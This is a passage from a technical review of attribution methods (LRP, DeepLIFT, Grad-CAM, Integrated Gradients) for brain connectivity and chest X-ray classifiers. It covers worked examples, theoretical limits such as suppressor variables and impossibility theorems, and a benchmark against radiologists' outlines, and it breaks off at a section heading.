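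Medical studies have used close variants. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applied the epsilon rule with ε = 1 to the final layer of its tissue classifiers and the alpha-beta rule to the convolutional layers. *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021), which includes a case study in autism, assigned the rules to layers in the same way for EEG recordings, with α = 2 and β = 1.

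This recipe does not apply directly to connectivity matrices. A fully connected network that receives the edges as a list has no convolutional layers, so every layer uses the basic or epsilon rule. BrainNetCNN's row-and-column filters are called convolutional, but each one covers all of a region's connections, much as a fully connected layer would, so a researcher could justify using the rule for either type of layer.

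### When LRP equals gradient × input

In a ReLU network, the basic rule gives the same map as gradient × input. The proof works backwards from the output. Suppose that each neuron in some layer has the relevance Rⱼ = aⱼgⱼ, where gⱼ is the slope of the class score with respect to its activation. This is true at the output, where the relevance is the score and the slope is 1. An active ReLU neuron has aⱼ = zⱼ, so the basic rule becomes

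Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · zⱼgⱼ = aᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ.

The sum covers only the active neurons, since inactive ones have zero relevance and zero slope. By the chain rule, Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ is the slope of the score with respect to aᵢ, so the relation also holds one layer back, and so on down to the inputs. In the example, the slopes are 3 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. Multiplying them by the input values 2 and 1 gives relevances of 6 and −1, as before.

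Without biases, these products sum exactly to the class score. With biases, their sum usually differs from the score, but the two maps still agree if the denominator includes the bias, as in the formula Ancona and colleagues analysed. A small ε has little effect on the result. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) used a fairly large value, 0.1, at every layer of a ReLU network, and its maps still resembled gradient × input.

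Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues conclude that this result calls the usefulness of the basic rule into question. It also means that if LRP with a tiny ε and gradient × input highlight the same edges in a ReLU network, their agreement is not independent evidence, because both methods compute the same map.

The equality depends on the activation function. The basic rule replaces the slope of the function f at a neuron with the ratio f(z)/z. These are equal for a ReLU. The sigmoid, however, has a value of about 0.5 near z = 0, so at z = 0.01 the ratio is about 50 while the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP maps of networks with such functions concentrated on a few inputs and were not meaningful.

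### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT is a close relative of LRP that divides up a difference between two scores, one for the actual input x and one for a reference input x′. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) introduced the method and its central requirement, that the contributions add up to the difference from the reference. Software runs the network on both inputs, records all activations and starts the backward pass with f(x) − f(x′). With a dash for values under the reference input, the standard rule is

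Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ − z′ᵢⱼ) / (zⱼ − z′ⱼ) · Rⱼ.

The biases are the same in both runs, so they cancel in the subtraction and absorb no relevance. At each activation function, DeepLIFT uses the change in output divided by the change in input, rather than the slope at one point. This lets it handle the flat regions where gradient × input fails. For example, a neuron's output may have risen by 1 and levelled off by the time its input goes from a reference of 0 to 2. The ratio of the changes is then 1/2, and multiplying it by the input change of 2 recovers the full rise. *Integrated Gradients* gives the same answer in this example, and Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually approximates it well, especially for simple models.

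DeepLIFT is identical to the basic LRP rule when the reference is all zeros and the network has ReLU neurons and no biases. In practice, the methods differ because DeepLIFT requires the researcher to choose the reference explicitly. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) suggests asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits, it used all zeros, the value of the blank background. For DNA sequences, it used several shuffled copies of each sequence as references and averaged the results.

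### A missing connection

Whether a lost connection can appear in a map depends on the choice of reference. For example, suppose a linear model computes a disease score from the three edges between brain regions A, B and C, with weights of 1 for A–B, −1 for B–C and −2 for A–C. If a patient's correlations for these edges are 0.6, −0.4 and 0, the score is 0.6 + 0.4 + 0 = 1.0. Under the basic rule, an edge's relevance in a linear model is its weight times its value, which gives 0.6 for A–B, 0.4 for B–C and 0 for A–C.

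A healthy control has the same values for A–B and B–C, but an A–C correlation of 0.5. The control's score is 0.6 + 0.4 − 1.0 = 0. The missing A–C connection accounts for the entire difference between the two people's scores, but LRP gave it no relevance. With the control as the reference, DeepLIFT gives A–C a contribution of −2 × (0 − 0.5) = 1.0 and gives the other edges 0.

The patient's map can be computed under several rules. The z⁺ rule, in the version given in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026), sets negative weights and negative inputs to zero. The w² rule, one of the variants that *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) mentions, divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights.

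| Method | A–B | B–C | A–C (missing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Epsilon rule, ε = 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Gamma rule, γ = 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| z⁺ rule | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat rule | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| w² rule | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| DeepLIFT, control as reference | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The basic, epsilon, gamma, z⁺ and alpha-beta rules all multiply by the input's value, so an edge with a value of zero gets zero relevance, whatever its weight. The flat and w² rules don't use the input's value. They give the missing A–C edge some relevance, but they would divide a score of 1.0 in the same way for a person in whom that connection was intact.

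The alpha-beta rule has another problem with this patient. None of the three contributions is negative, so with α = 2 and β = 1 the negative half of the formula divides zero by zero. If the software sets that half to zero, the relevance adds up to 2.0 instead of 1.0. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) found the rule quite unstable when inputs or weights contained zeros and chose a simpler one.

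Setting A–B and B–C to zero would lower the patient's score from 1.0 to 0. The basic rule's map accurately describes that change, with relevance of 0.6 for A–B and 0.4 for B–C. But the map does not describe how the patient differs from a healthy person, which a neurologist usually wants to know.

The problem is clearest in structural matrices, where a lost tract becomes an entry of exactly zero. Functional correlations are rarely exactly zero, but the basic rule, like *Integrated Gradients* with an all-zero reference, would count a weakened A–C connection as evidence against the disease.

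The problem remains in networks with hidden layers. A hidden neuron can detect the loss of A–C by computing ReLU(0.5 − x), where x is the edge's correlation. The neuron is inactive in the control. In the patient, x is 0, so the neuron's activation of 0.5 comes entirely from the bias. The basic rule therefore assigns all of the neuron's relevance to the bias and none to the edge. A researcher can detect the missing relevance by comparing the map's total with the class score, but the shortfall does not identify the edge responsible.

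Changing how the data represent absence does help. Bach and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with white pixels coded as −1 and black ones as 1, so that blank areas could receive relevance. The map for a "4" showed strong positive evidence in the blank space at the top, where a stroke would turn the digit into a "9". For a connectivity matrix, a researcher can subtract each edge's average across controls before training. If the control above is that average, the patient's inputs become 0, 0 and −0.5, and the basic rule assigns all the relevance, 1.0, to A–C.

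Another remedy is to publish the controls' maps for the same disease score. Gradient × input gives the control 0.6, 0.4 and −1.0, and comparing these with the patient's 0.6, 0.4 and 0 shows the lost edge. Software that applies the epsilon rule starts from the control's score, which is 0, so it produces a blank map. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives a related reason for computing LRP as gradient × input, namely that the effect of ε is arbitrary and grows as the denominator shrinks.

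When the reference is a control, the map reflects every difference from the patient that affects the score, including differences in age, head motion or scanner. An average control may also have a combination of correlations that no real person has, so the network may respond to it unpredictably. Computing a map against each of several matched controls and averaging the maps, as in the DNA analysis with shuffled sequences, avoids relying on a single artificial reference.

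### Negative correlations

An edge's relevance and correlation can have opposite signs. In the example, B–C has a correlation of −0.4 but a relevance of 0.4, because the model treats a negative correlation there as evidence for disease. Positive relevance therefore does not mean that a connection is strong, or stronger in patients than in controls. To determine this, a reader needs the correlations of both groups as well as the map.

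Negative inputs also cause problems for rules designed for images. The gamma rule favours positive contributions only if activations are positive, as they are after a ReLU. A–B and B–C both raise the patient's score, but B–C does so through a negative weight and a negative input. The rule enlarges only the positive weight, so A–B rises from 0.60 to 0.75 and B–C falls to 0.25. The z⁺ rule removes B–C altogether. An alpha-beta rule that sorts the products of weight and input avoids this error because it counts both edges as positive evidence. Some software sorts by the sign of the weight instead, so a study should state which version it used in the first layer.

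The meaning of a zero correlation depends on preprocessing. Some researchers remove the average signal of the whole brain before computing correlations, which makes many correlations negative. An edge that was slightly positive may become slightly negative, and under the basic rule its relevance then changes sign if the weight stays the same.

### From edges to regions

Researchers often sum edge relevance by region, because 90 regions are easier to read than 4,005 edges. Summing also averages out some of the random error in the edge values. Each edge connects two regions, so giving half of its relevance to each keeps the map's total relevance unchanged. If the two copies of an edge in the matrix have separate relevance values, the researcher adds them first.

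For the patient in the example, the basic rule gives 0.3 to region A, 0.5 to B and 0.2 to C, so B ranks first even though it has no part in the missing connection. With the control as the reference, A and C get 0.5 each and B gets 0.

Summing can also hide a region whose edges have opposite signs. In the control's gradient × input map, region A has one edge of 0.6 and one of −1.0. Half their sum is −0.2, so A ranks below B, which has 0.5. If the researcher adds absolute values instead, A gets 0.8 and ranks first, but the regional values no longer add up to the score. The number of edges also affects the ranking. In a 90-region atlas, a region with 89 edges of 0.01 outranks a region whose only relevant edge has 0.5. The regional ranking does not show whether a region has a broad, weak pattern or one strong connection, so researchers should publish the edge values with it.

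### Comparison with Grad-CAM

LRP has finer resolution than Grad-CAM because it gives every entry of a matrix its own value, whereas one Grad-CAM cell can cover hundreds of entries. An LRP map may still fail to isolate an edge. With row-and-column filters, the slopes are blurred, and the basic rule multiplies them by the edge values, so its map is blurred too.

LRP also keeps negative evidence under most rules, while the final ReLU in Grad-CAM removes it. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* displayed evidence for a class in red and evidence against it in blue. For a classifier with two classes, a doctor can therefore see the evidence for each class in one map.

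Grad-CAM has an advantage with missing connections. It multiplies slopes by the activations of a feature map instead of by the input, so it can highlight a place where the input is zero. If a convolutional layer contained the neuron ReLU(0.5 − x) from the example above, the cell at the lost edge would be active and could appear in the map. On a connectivity matrix, this only helps if the layer still has one cell per edge.

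Grad-CAM and LRP suit different networks. Grad-CAM requires feature maps and gradients, while LRP requires a rule for every type of layer but, as Bach and colleagues point out, not differentiable neurons. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) adds that the principle behind LRP applies to any network without loops. It also applies to recurrent networks, which reuse the same neurons at each time step, if they are first unrolled in time.

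This flexibility requires more choices. A Grad-CAM user chooses a layer and a class, while an LRP user chooses a class, a rule for each layer, the constants in those rules and how to treat the biases. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* says the main problem with the modified rules is that these settings must be adjusted to each dataset. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the reference and the conservation rule among five hidden choices behind attribution maps and proposes a checklist for reporting them.

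Tuning LRP settings automatically still requires choosing what to optimize. *EVO-LRP* (2025) used an evolutionary search to find settings that score well on faithfulness, sensitivity or sparseness, then combined the resulting maps. It also subtracted the relevance common to all classes and capped the highest and lowest 1% of values. For a photograph, the combined map looked sharper than those from Grad-CAM or basic LRP. On a matrix with 4,005 edges, the same cap would give the same value to the 40 or so edges with the highest relevance, which are the ones connectivity researchers want to rank.

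### Graph networks and transformers

Graph neural networks complicate LRP because the connectivity matrix can supply both the connection strengths between regions and the regions' features. For each region, a typical layer sums the other regions' features, weighted by the strength of their connections to it. If LRP treats these strengths as fixed weights, it assigns relevance only to the features. Edges then receive relevance only if the features are rows of the matrix, and that relevance reflects their role as features, not as connection strengths.

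Gradient × input breaks conservation when a connection and the feature it multiplies are both treated as inputs. Suppose a connection of 0.5 multiplies a feature of 2, which gives an output of 1. Gradient × input assigns 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the connection and 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the feature, so the total is 2, twice the output. A researcher can restore conservation by giving each factor half of the output or giving all of it to one factor, but conservation does not determine which choice is right.

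*Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* compared the epsilon, z⁺, gamma and alpha-beta rules on synthetic graphs. It applied every rule to the same trained model and held-out graphs, so any difference between the maps came from the rule alone. Brain studies could use the same design to test how much their highlighted regions depend on the LRP rule.

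Transformers contain similar products. An attention step computes a weight for every pair of tokens, multiplies each token's content by its weight and adds the results. Ancona and colleagues showed that multiplications inside recurrent networks can stop DeepLIFT's contributions from adding up to the difference in the score. In a transformer, software can treat the attention weights as constants and pass all relevance to the content, or divide the relevance between the weights and the content.

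*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* shows that gradient × input is equivalent to the epsilon rule with ε = 0 for the linear layers of a transformer. Software can therefore use ordinary backpropagation for these layers and needs special rules only for attention and the other non-linear steps.

If a transformer receives each region's row of the matrix as a token, an edge may affect the score mainly by changing how much attention the network gives to a region, rather than through the content it adds. LRP ignores that influence when it treats attention weights as constants, so even an edge with a nonzero value can receive little relevance.

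## Mathematical results on what an attribution map can show

A proof about an attribution method holds for any network that meets its assumptions, whether the input is a chest X-ray or a connectivity matrix, and it does not require anyone to recognise the right answer in the input. To apply a theorem to matrices, a researcher only has to check whether its assumptions fit them, and some assumptions fit matrices better than images.

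### Edges that only carry noise

A suppressor variable is an input that carries no information about the class by itself but helps a model cancel noise in another input. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a small example that goes back to a 2014 paper by Stefan Haufe and co-workers. The signal z is 1 in patients and −1 in controls, and η is noise unrelated to the disease. One edge contains both, x₁ = z + η, and another contains only the noise, x₂ = η. A model that uses only x₂ can do no better than chance, and one that uses only x₁ makes mistakes when the noise is large. The best linear model computes x₁ − x₂ = z and classifies every subject correctly.

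In a patient with a noise of 2, the edges are 3 and 2 and the score is 1. Gradient × input, the basic LRP rule and *Integrated Gradients* with an all-zero reference all attribute 3 to x₁ and −2 to x₂. A control with the same noise has edges of 1 and 2, which get attributions of 1 and −2. A reader would conclude from the patient's map that x₂ is evidence against the disease, but x₂ gets the same attribution in the control, where it is larger in magnitude than that of x₁.

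Keeping only the top-ranked edges does not solve the problem, because the suppressor can outrank the informative edge. If the two edges share only part of their noise, with correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the best weight for x₂ is −c·s₁/s₂ times the weight for x₁. For one setting that Wilming and colleagues plot (c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5), the suppressor's weight is slightly larger than the informative edge's, and they note that it can be more than twice as large. Keeping only positive evidence, as Grad-CAM and the z⁺ rule do, does not help either. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the noise enters x₁ with the opposite sign, so the best model adds the two inputs and the suppressor has a positive weight.

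Wilming and colleagues derive the same result for several other methods, including SHAP, which averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs. They also show that removing x₂ increases the model's error, so the suppressor would also appear important in a test that deletes inputs.

Suppressors can occur in images. Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, suggest that healthy background tissue in an MRI scan could help a network subtract the background from a lesion. Suppressors can arise in more ways in functional connectivity matrices. When a person moves in the scanner, the signal changes in many regions at once, and so do many correlations. An edge that varies with head motion but not with the disease gives the network a measure of the motion, which it can subtract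 from other edges. Edges that share a region also share its noise. In a 90-region atlas, each region's time series enters 89 edges, so a poor signal from one region disturbs all of them. Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, give high correlations between inputs as one reason the weights of linear brain classifiers are hard to interpret.

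If patients move more than controls, the motion edge differs between the groups and becomes a confounder. The network may then be using motion to make the diagnosis, whereas it uses a suppressor to correct for motion. Wilming and colleagues point out that attribution methods do not distinguish the two cases, although a hospital would welcome a network that corrects for motion and reject one that bases its diagnosis on it.

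Nobody knows how often suppressors distort published maps. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes the effect as hard to estimate and likely to vary between fields.

### Turning weights into patterns

The 2014 paper also proposed a remedy for linear models, which replaces each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output. With w for the weights, Σₓ for the covariance matrix of the inputs and f(x) for the output, the pattern is

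a = Σₓw / Var(f(x)).

The weights describe how to combine the edges to estimate the disease, while the pattern describes how each edge varies with that estimate. In the example, if the noise has a variance of 4, then x₁ has a variance of 5, x₂ has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 4. With weights of 1 and −1, the output's covariance is 5 − 4 = 1 with x₁ and 4 − 4 = 0 with x₂. Dividing these by the output's variance, which is 1, gives the pattern (1, 0), so the suppressor x₂ has a value of 0.

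Connectivity researchers already use this transformation. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applied it to the weights of support vector machines, a kind of linear classifier, in four experiments. It omitted the division by the output's variance. When there is one output, that division rescales every edge by the same factor. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings*, which decoded speech from brain recordings, used the full formula.

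A pattern depends on how good the model is. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results*, which predicted age from functional connectivity, notes that the transformation measures covariance with the predicted age rather than the actual age. If a poor model uses only x₁, its pattern is 5/5 = 1 for x₁ and 4/5 = 0.8 for x₂, the noise edge. The pattern is therefore not a faithful attribution map, because it gives 0.8 to an edge that the poor model ignores and zero to an edge that the best model uses.

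The pattern describes a whole group of people and cannot explain one patient's score. It also contains sampling error. With 4,005 edges and a 5% significance threshold, about 200 edges would pass by chance even if none varied with the output. The formula applies only to linear models, but Haufe and colleagues cite two extensions to non-linear models, PatternGAM and PatternLocal, which exclude suppressors under certain conditions.

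### Whether marking a suppressor is an error

Haufe and colleagues consider a map wrong if it marks x₂ as important. They propose that a method should at least satisfy the statistical association property, which requires every input it marks as important to be statistically associated with the class. Gradients, LRP and Integrated Gradients all fail this requirement.

The opposing view follows from the definition of faithfulness. A map that marks x₂ is faithful because the model uses x₂, and the reader is mistaken to treat the edge as a biomarker, a measurable sign of disease. The two-edge model supports this view, since changing x₂ alone from 2 to 0 raises the patient's score from 1 to 3, as the contribution of −2 implies.

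However, "use" has more than one meaning here. If the person moves more and the noise rises from 2 to 5, the edges become 6 and 5, and the score is still 1. The model subtracts x₂ so that its output does not depend on the noise. Haufe and colleagues argue that such examples call into question the idea of a model "using a feature".

| Question about x₂ | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the score change if only this entry changes? | Yes |
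| Does the model predict less well without it? | Yes |
| Does the score change when the noise changes? | No |
| Does the edge differ between patients and controls? | No |

An attribution map can be used to answer the question in the first row. Blaming the reader is fair if an engineer only wants to know how the score responds to single entries. It is a weak defence of a study that publishes a map to name the connections a disease affects, because that claim depends on the answer to the question in the last row. An engineer looking for shortcuts also needs more than the map, because a highlighted motion edge could be a suppressor or a confounder. Comparing the edge between patients and controls in the training data would help show which it is.

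The statistical association property can exclude edges that are informative only in combination. Suppose two edges are both strong or both weak in patients, while in controls one is strong and the other weak. If each edge is strong in half of each group, neither is associated with the disease by itself, so a map that marked either one would violate the property. Yet the two edges together identify every patient, and neither is there to cancel noise in the other. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their definition considers one input at a time and that interactions need further work. Haufe and colleagues call the property necessary but not sufficient, and a confounded edge would satisfy it.

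A symmetric matrix contains each edge twice, so networks that give identical scores can have different gradients. Suppose one network computes 3a, where a is the upper copy of an edge, and another computes 5a − 2a′, where a′ is the lower copy. Both scores equal 3a because the copies are equal, but the gradients with respect to a and a′ are 3 and 0 in the first network and 5 and −2 in the second. Adding the signed values gives 3 for both networks, whereas adding absolute values gives 3 and 7. Researchers who merge the two halves of a map should therefore add the signed values before taking any absolute values.

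*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) describes a similar case in forecasting and proposes two conditions for a correct method. Two models that agree on all realistic data must receive the same map, and an input must get zero if it adds no information about the output beyond what the other inputs provide. The second condition allows a map to mark the suppressor, because the output still depends on x₂ when x₁ is fixed. It therefore conflicts with the statistical association property. A full connectivity matrix contains each edge twice, and neither copy adds information to the other, so the second condition would also give every edge zero unless the researcher used only half of the matrix. The first condition has a drawback too, because two networks that agree on all current data may behave differently with a new scanner, and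 their maps could not show this.

### LRP rules that ignore the later layers

Some LRP rules produce nearly the same map regardless of what the last layers compute. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, prove this for the z⁺ rule, which is the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0. This rule passes relevance back through each layer by multiplying it by a matrix with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. The last layers can therefore change only the scale or sign of the map.

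Suppose every layer has two neurons. Each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron in the same position in the layer below and 40% to the other neuron in that layer. The relevance starts as (1, 0) for class A and (0, 1) for class B.

| Layers passed | Relevance for class A | Relevance for class B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.600, 0.400) | (0.400, 0.600) |
| 2 | (0.520, 0.480) | (0.480, 0.520) |
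| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

After three layers, the maps for two opposite answers are almost the same. Negative entries can prevent this, because they let relevance cancel as well as mix.

The theorem applies to an infinite sequence of layers, so Sixt and colleagues also measured the effect in three real image networks, using 200 images. They passed random relevance vectors backwards through each network and compared the results by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. For the z⁺ rule, the median similarity exceeded 0.999999 even in a network with six layers. Replacing the later layers' weights with random ones also left the maps this rule produced nearly unchanged.

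| Method | Influence of the later layers |
|---|---|
| Basic rule | Remains, because the map equals gradient × input in ReLU networks |
| z⁺ rule and w² rule | Shrinks with depth, by proof |
| Alpha-beta rule, α = 2, β = 1 | Shrinks with depth, by experiment |
| Basic rule in dense layers, alpha-beta rule in convolutional layers | Partly remains |
| DeepLIFT | Remains, because positive and negative relevance mix |
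| *Integrated Gradients* and Grad-CAM | Remains, because they do not modify backpropagation |

The epsilon rule with a small ε stays close to the basic rule, so it should also avoid the problem. The gamma rule approaches the z⁺ rule as γ grows, at least for positive activations, so a large γ should bring the problem back. PatternAttribution, which extends the weight-to-pattern idea to deep networks, also lost the influence of the later layers in the experiments.

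The combination of rules that practitioners recommend only partly solves the problem. With this combination, the dense layers of the image network VGG16 could strengthen or weaken parts of the map but not change the details within them. In the deeper ResNet-50, the combination did not solve the problem.

The result matters for connectivity classifiers because fully connected layers satisfy the theorem's conditions and lose information faster than convolutional ones, but these classifiers often have few layers, which limits the loss. A researcher can check for the problem by computing the maps for "patient" and "control" from the same matrix. If the two maps are nearly identical after rescaling, they do not explain why the network chose one class over the other.

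Sixt and colleagues suggest that the defect may be less serious in Alzheimer's disease, because local features of the scan are predictive and the disease affects the whole brain. But a map of such features would still not show which ones the later layers used. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) instead interprets these maps as the input information that enters the decision, rather than a score for each input. Even if that is correct, a researcher could not use such a map to rank edges by their contribution.

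### Questions that a complete map cannot answer

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study methods that are complete and linear. The contributions from a complete method add up to the difference between the score and the reference score. When a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, a linear method gives each input the contribution it would get from its own function alone. *Integrated Gradients* and SHAP are both complete and linear.

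The theorem asks whether a user can infer from an input's attribution how the score responds to moderate changes in that input. It makes two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around its present value, and some reference values lie outside the range of interest.
- The possible models include functions that behave in any chosen way within that range and consist of straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size can represent such functions.

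Under these assumptions, no test based on the attribution is guaranteed to beat random guessing. For example, a rule that detects at least 70% of the cases in which the score responds to an edge can also raise a false alarm in 70% of the cases in which the score does not respond.

Two models that each take a single edge as input show why. The edge's value is 0.5 and its reference value is 0. Model A's score is 0 up to an edge value of 0.3, then rises with a slope of 1, reaching 0.2 at 0.5. Model B's score rises from 0 with a slope of 1 up to an edge value of 0.35, then falls with a slope of −1, also reaching 0.2 at 0.5. Completeness requires an attribution of 0.2 in both cases, but strengthening the connection slightly raises Model A's score and lowers Model B's. A positive attribution therefore does not imply that a stronger connection would raise the score, and an attribution of zero does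 not imply that the model ignores the edge.

This is a worst-case result. It means that a user cannot rely on a trained network's map without knowing more about the network, though the map may still be correct. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, using ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and *Integrated Gradients* were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to guessing. The researchers suspect that the networks for tabular data were simpler. A connectivity classifier has as many inputs as an image network but may be nearly linear, so it is unclear which result applies to it.

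The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM or the plain gradient, because neither is complete. It also does not cover the basic LRP rule in ReLU networks with biases. In those networks, dividing an edge's relevance by its value gives the slope, if the value is not zero. Slopes describe the effect of very small changes, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is reliable for these. In linear models, the slope is the same everywhere, so all the methods they tested can also show the effect of larger changes.

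For other models, a researcher can change the input and run the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs needed when the score cannot change faster than the input. If a 5% change in one edge can move the score by 1%, five runs detect this 92% of the time, and they never give a false positive. Ten inputs that change together require about 20,000 runs, and the number grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so testing all 89 edges of a region together this way is impossible.

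Changing one edge at a time can also produce matrices that no brain could have. If regions A and B correlate at 0.9, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62. Setting it to 0 therefore tests the network on an impossible input.

### Scoring correlated edges together

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (ordering every pair of inputs) at the same time. The proof requires that equally good models can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. Connectivity studies probably meet this condition often, since they have many correlated edges and few people. A ranking that is faithful to each network must then change from one network to the next.

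*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attribution to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions that depend on one group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups of inputs instead. In the noise example, x₁ and x₂ together get 3 − 2 = 1, which is the patient's signal. A connectivity researcher could score all the edges between two sets of regions this way, but the score would not show which individual edges mattered.

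## Comparisons with radiologists' outlines

To measure how good the attribution maps from a hospital's own X-ray software are, researchers usually ask radiologists to outline each finding by hand, then calculate how well the map matches the outline. They need this comparison because the mathematical results do not measure the quality of a particular system's maps.

### Scoring a map against an outline

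An outline marks each pixel as inside or outside, while an attribution map gives each pixel a value on a continuous scale. Researchers therefore choose a cutoff and count every pixel above it as highlighted. Otsu's method, a common automatic choice, sets the cutoff where the two groups of pixels differ most in brightness.

Intersection over union (IoU) measures the overlap between the highlight and the outline by dividing the area they share by the area that at least one of them covers. Suppose a radiologist outlines 30,000 pixels of fluid around a lung, and the map highlights 50,000 pixels, of which 20,000 lie inside the outline. Together they cover 30,000 + 50,000 − 20,000 = 60,000 pixels, so the IoU is 20,000 / 60,000, or 0.33. The map covers two thirds of the outlined fluid, but the 30,000 highlighted pixels outside the outline lower the IoU.

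Hit rate is the share of images in which the map's brightest pixel lies inside the radiologist's outline, so it does not depend on the size of the highlight.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) does not depend on a single cutoff. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the outline, here 20,000 / 50,000 = 0.4. Recall is the share of outlined pixels that the map highlights, here 0.67. Software computes both at every cutoff, plots precision against recall and measures the area under the curve. A map of random values scores roughly the fraction of the image that the outline covers. An AUPRC of 0.2 is therefore well above chance for a tiny finding but no better than chance for one that fills a fifth of the image.

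### Seven methods and two groups of radiologists

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten chest X-ray findings. Two radiologists outlined the findings in a test set of 668 X-rays from 500 patients to provide the reference. Three other radiologists independently outlined the same findings, and their agreement with the reference served as the human benchmark. This benchmark shows how much of a map's shortfall is due to ordinary disagreement about where a finding ends. Agreement was highest for an enlarged heart, with an average intersection over union (IoU) of only 0.720.

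The seven methods were Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP and occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the prediction changes. The researchers ran Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients on three network architectures, but the other four only on DenseNet121. Grad-CAM with DenseNet121 generally located findings best, though LRP's lower standing is based on that one architecture. All seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists.

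The detailed comparison with the radiologists used Grad-CAM on DenseNet121. It covered only X-rays in which the network had detected the finding, because the radiologists knew which findings were present.

| Grad-CAM against the human benchmark | Overlap | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average shortfall (95% confidence interval) | 26.6% (18.1–35.0%) | 29.4% (15.0–43.2%) |
| Findings on which Grad-CAM was significantly worse | 5 | 7 |
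| Findings on which it was significantly better | 2 | 0 |
| Shortfall for lung lesions, the largest gap | 76.2% | 65.9% |

The shortfalls are relative to the radiologists' scores. If the radiologists had an IoU of 0.50, a map 26.6% worse would have 0.37. Grad-CAM had a higher overlap than the radiologists for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), where the margin was 56.1%. It did not have a higher hit rate for either finding, so the higher overlap may partly reflect differences in how radiologists draw the borders of these findings.

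These percentages come from the preprint. In the journal abstract of October 2022, Saporta and colleagues describe the same ranking in words. They link the largest gaps to small findings and complex shapes, whereas the preprint's abstract also lists findings with several separate parts. The preprint's regressions support the number of parts as a factor only for the gap in hit rate.

Saporta and colleagues averaged the predictions and maps of several saved versions of each network, which also improved the maps. With only the single best version, overlap was worse for all ten findings and hit rate was worse for six. A hospital that runs one network should therefore expect its maps to match radiologists' outlines less closely.

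### A good classifier with a poor map

Support devices, such as pacemakers, catheters and breathing tubes, had a classification AUC of 0.969, one of the highest of the ten findings, but their Grad-CAM maps were among the worst, with an IoU of 0.163 and a hit rate of 0.357. The radiologists' hit rate was above 0.9, so they largely agreed on where the devices were.

Low resolution can explain much of the poor overlap. The Grad-CAM maps had 14 × 14 cells, which software enlarged to fit X-rays usually about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covered about 143 pixels in each direction. If a catheter 20 pixels wide runs straight down a column of cells, a map that highlights exactly those cells has an IoU of about 20 / 143, or 0.14, even though the catheter lies entirely inside the highlighted area. The brightest pixel can also easily fall just beside such a thin object, which lowers the hit rate.

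The network may also have used features outside the outlines. The radiologists were told to leave out ECG leads and stickers. If patients with ECG leads often have catheters too, a network could learn to use the leads, and a faithful map would then highlight them instead of the outlined area. The scores cannot distinguish this explanation from low resolution.

Across all findings, overlap rose with the size of the finding and fell as its shape became longer or more irregular. It also rose with the network's confidence, but the correlation was only 0.285 with the ten findings combined. Saporta and colleagues suggest that maps may be safer to use when the network is confident, but with a correlation this weak, many confident predictions still have poor maps.

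### Eight methods and four criteria

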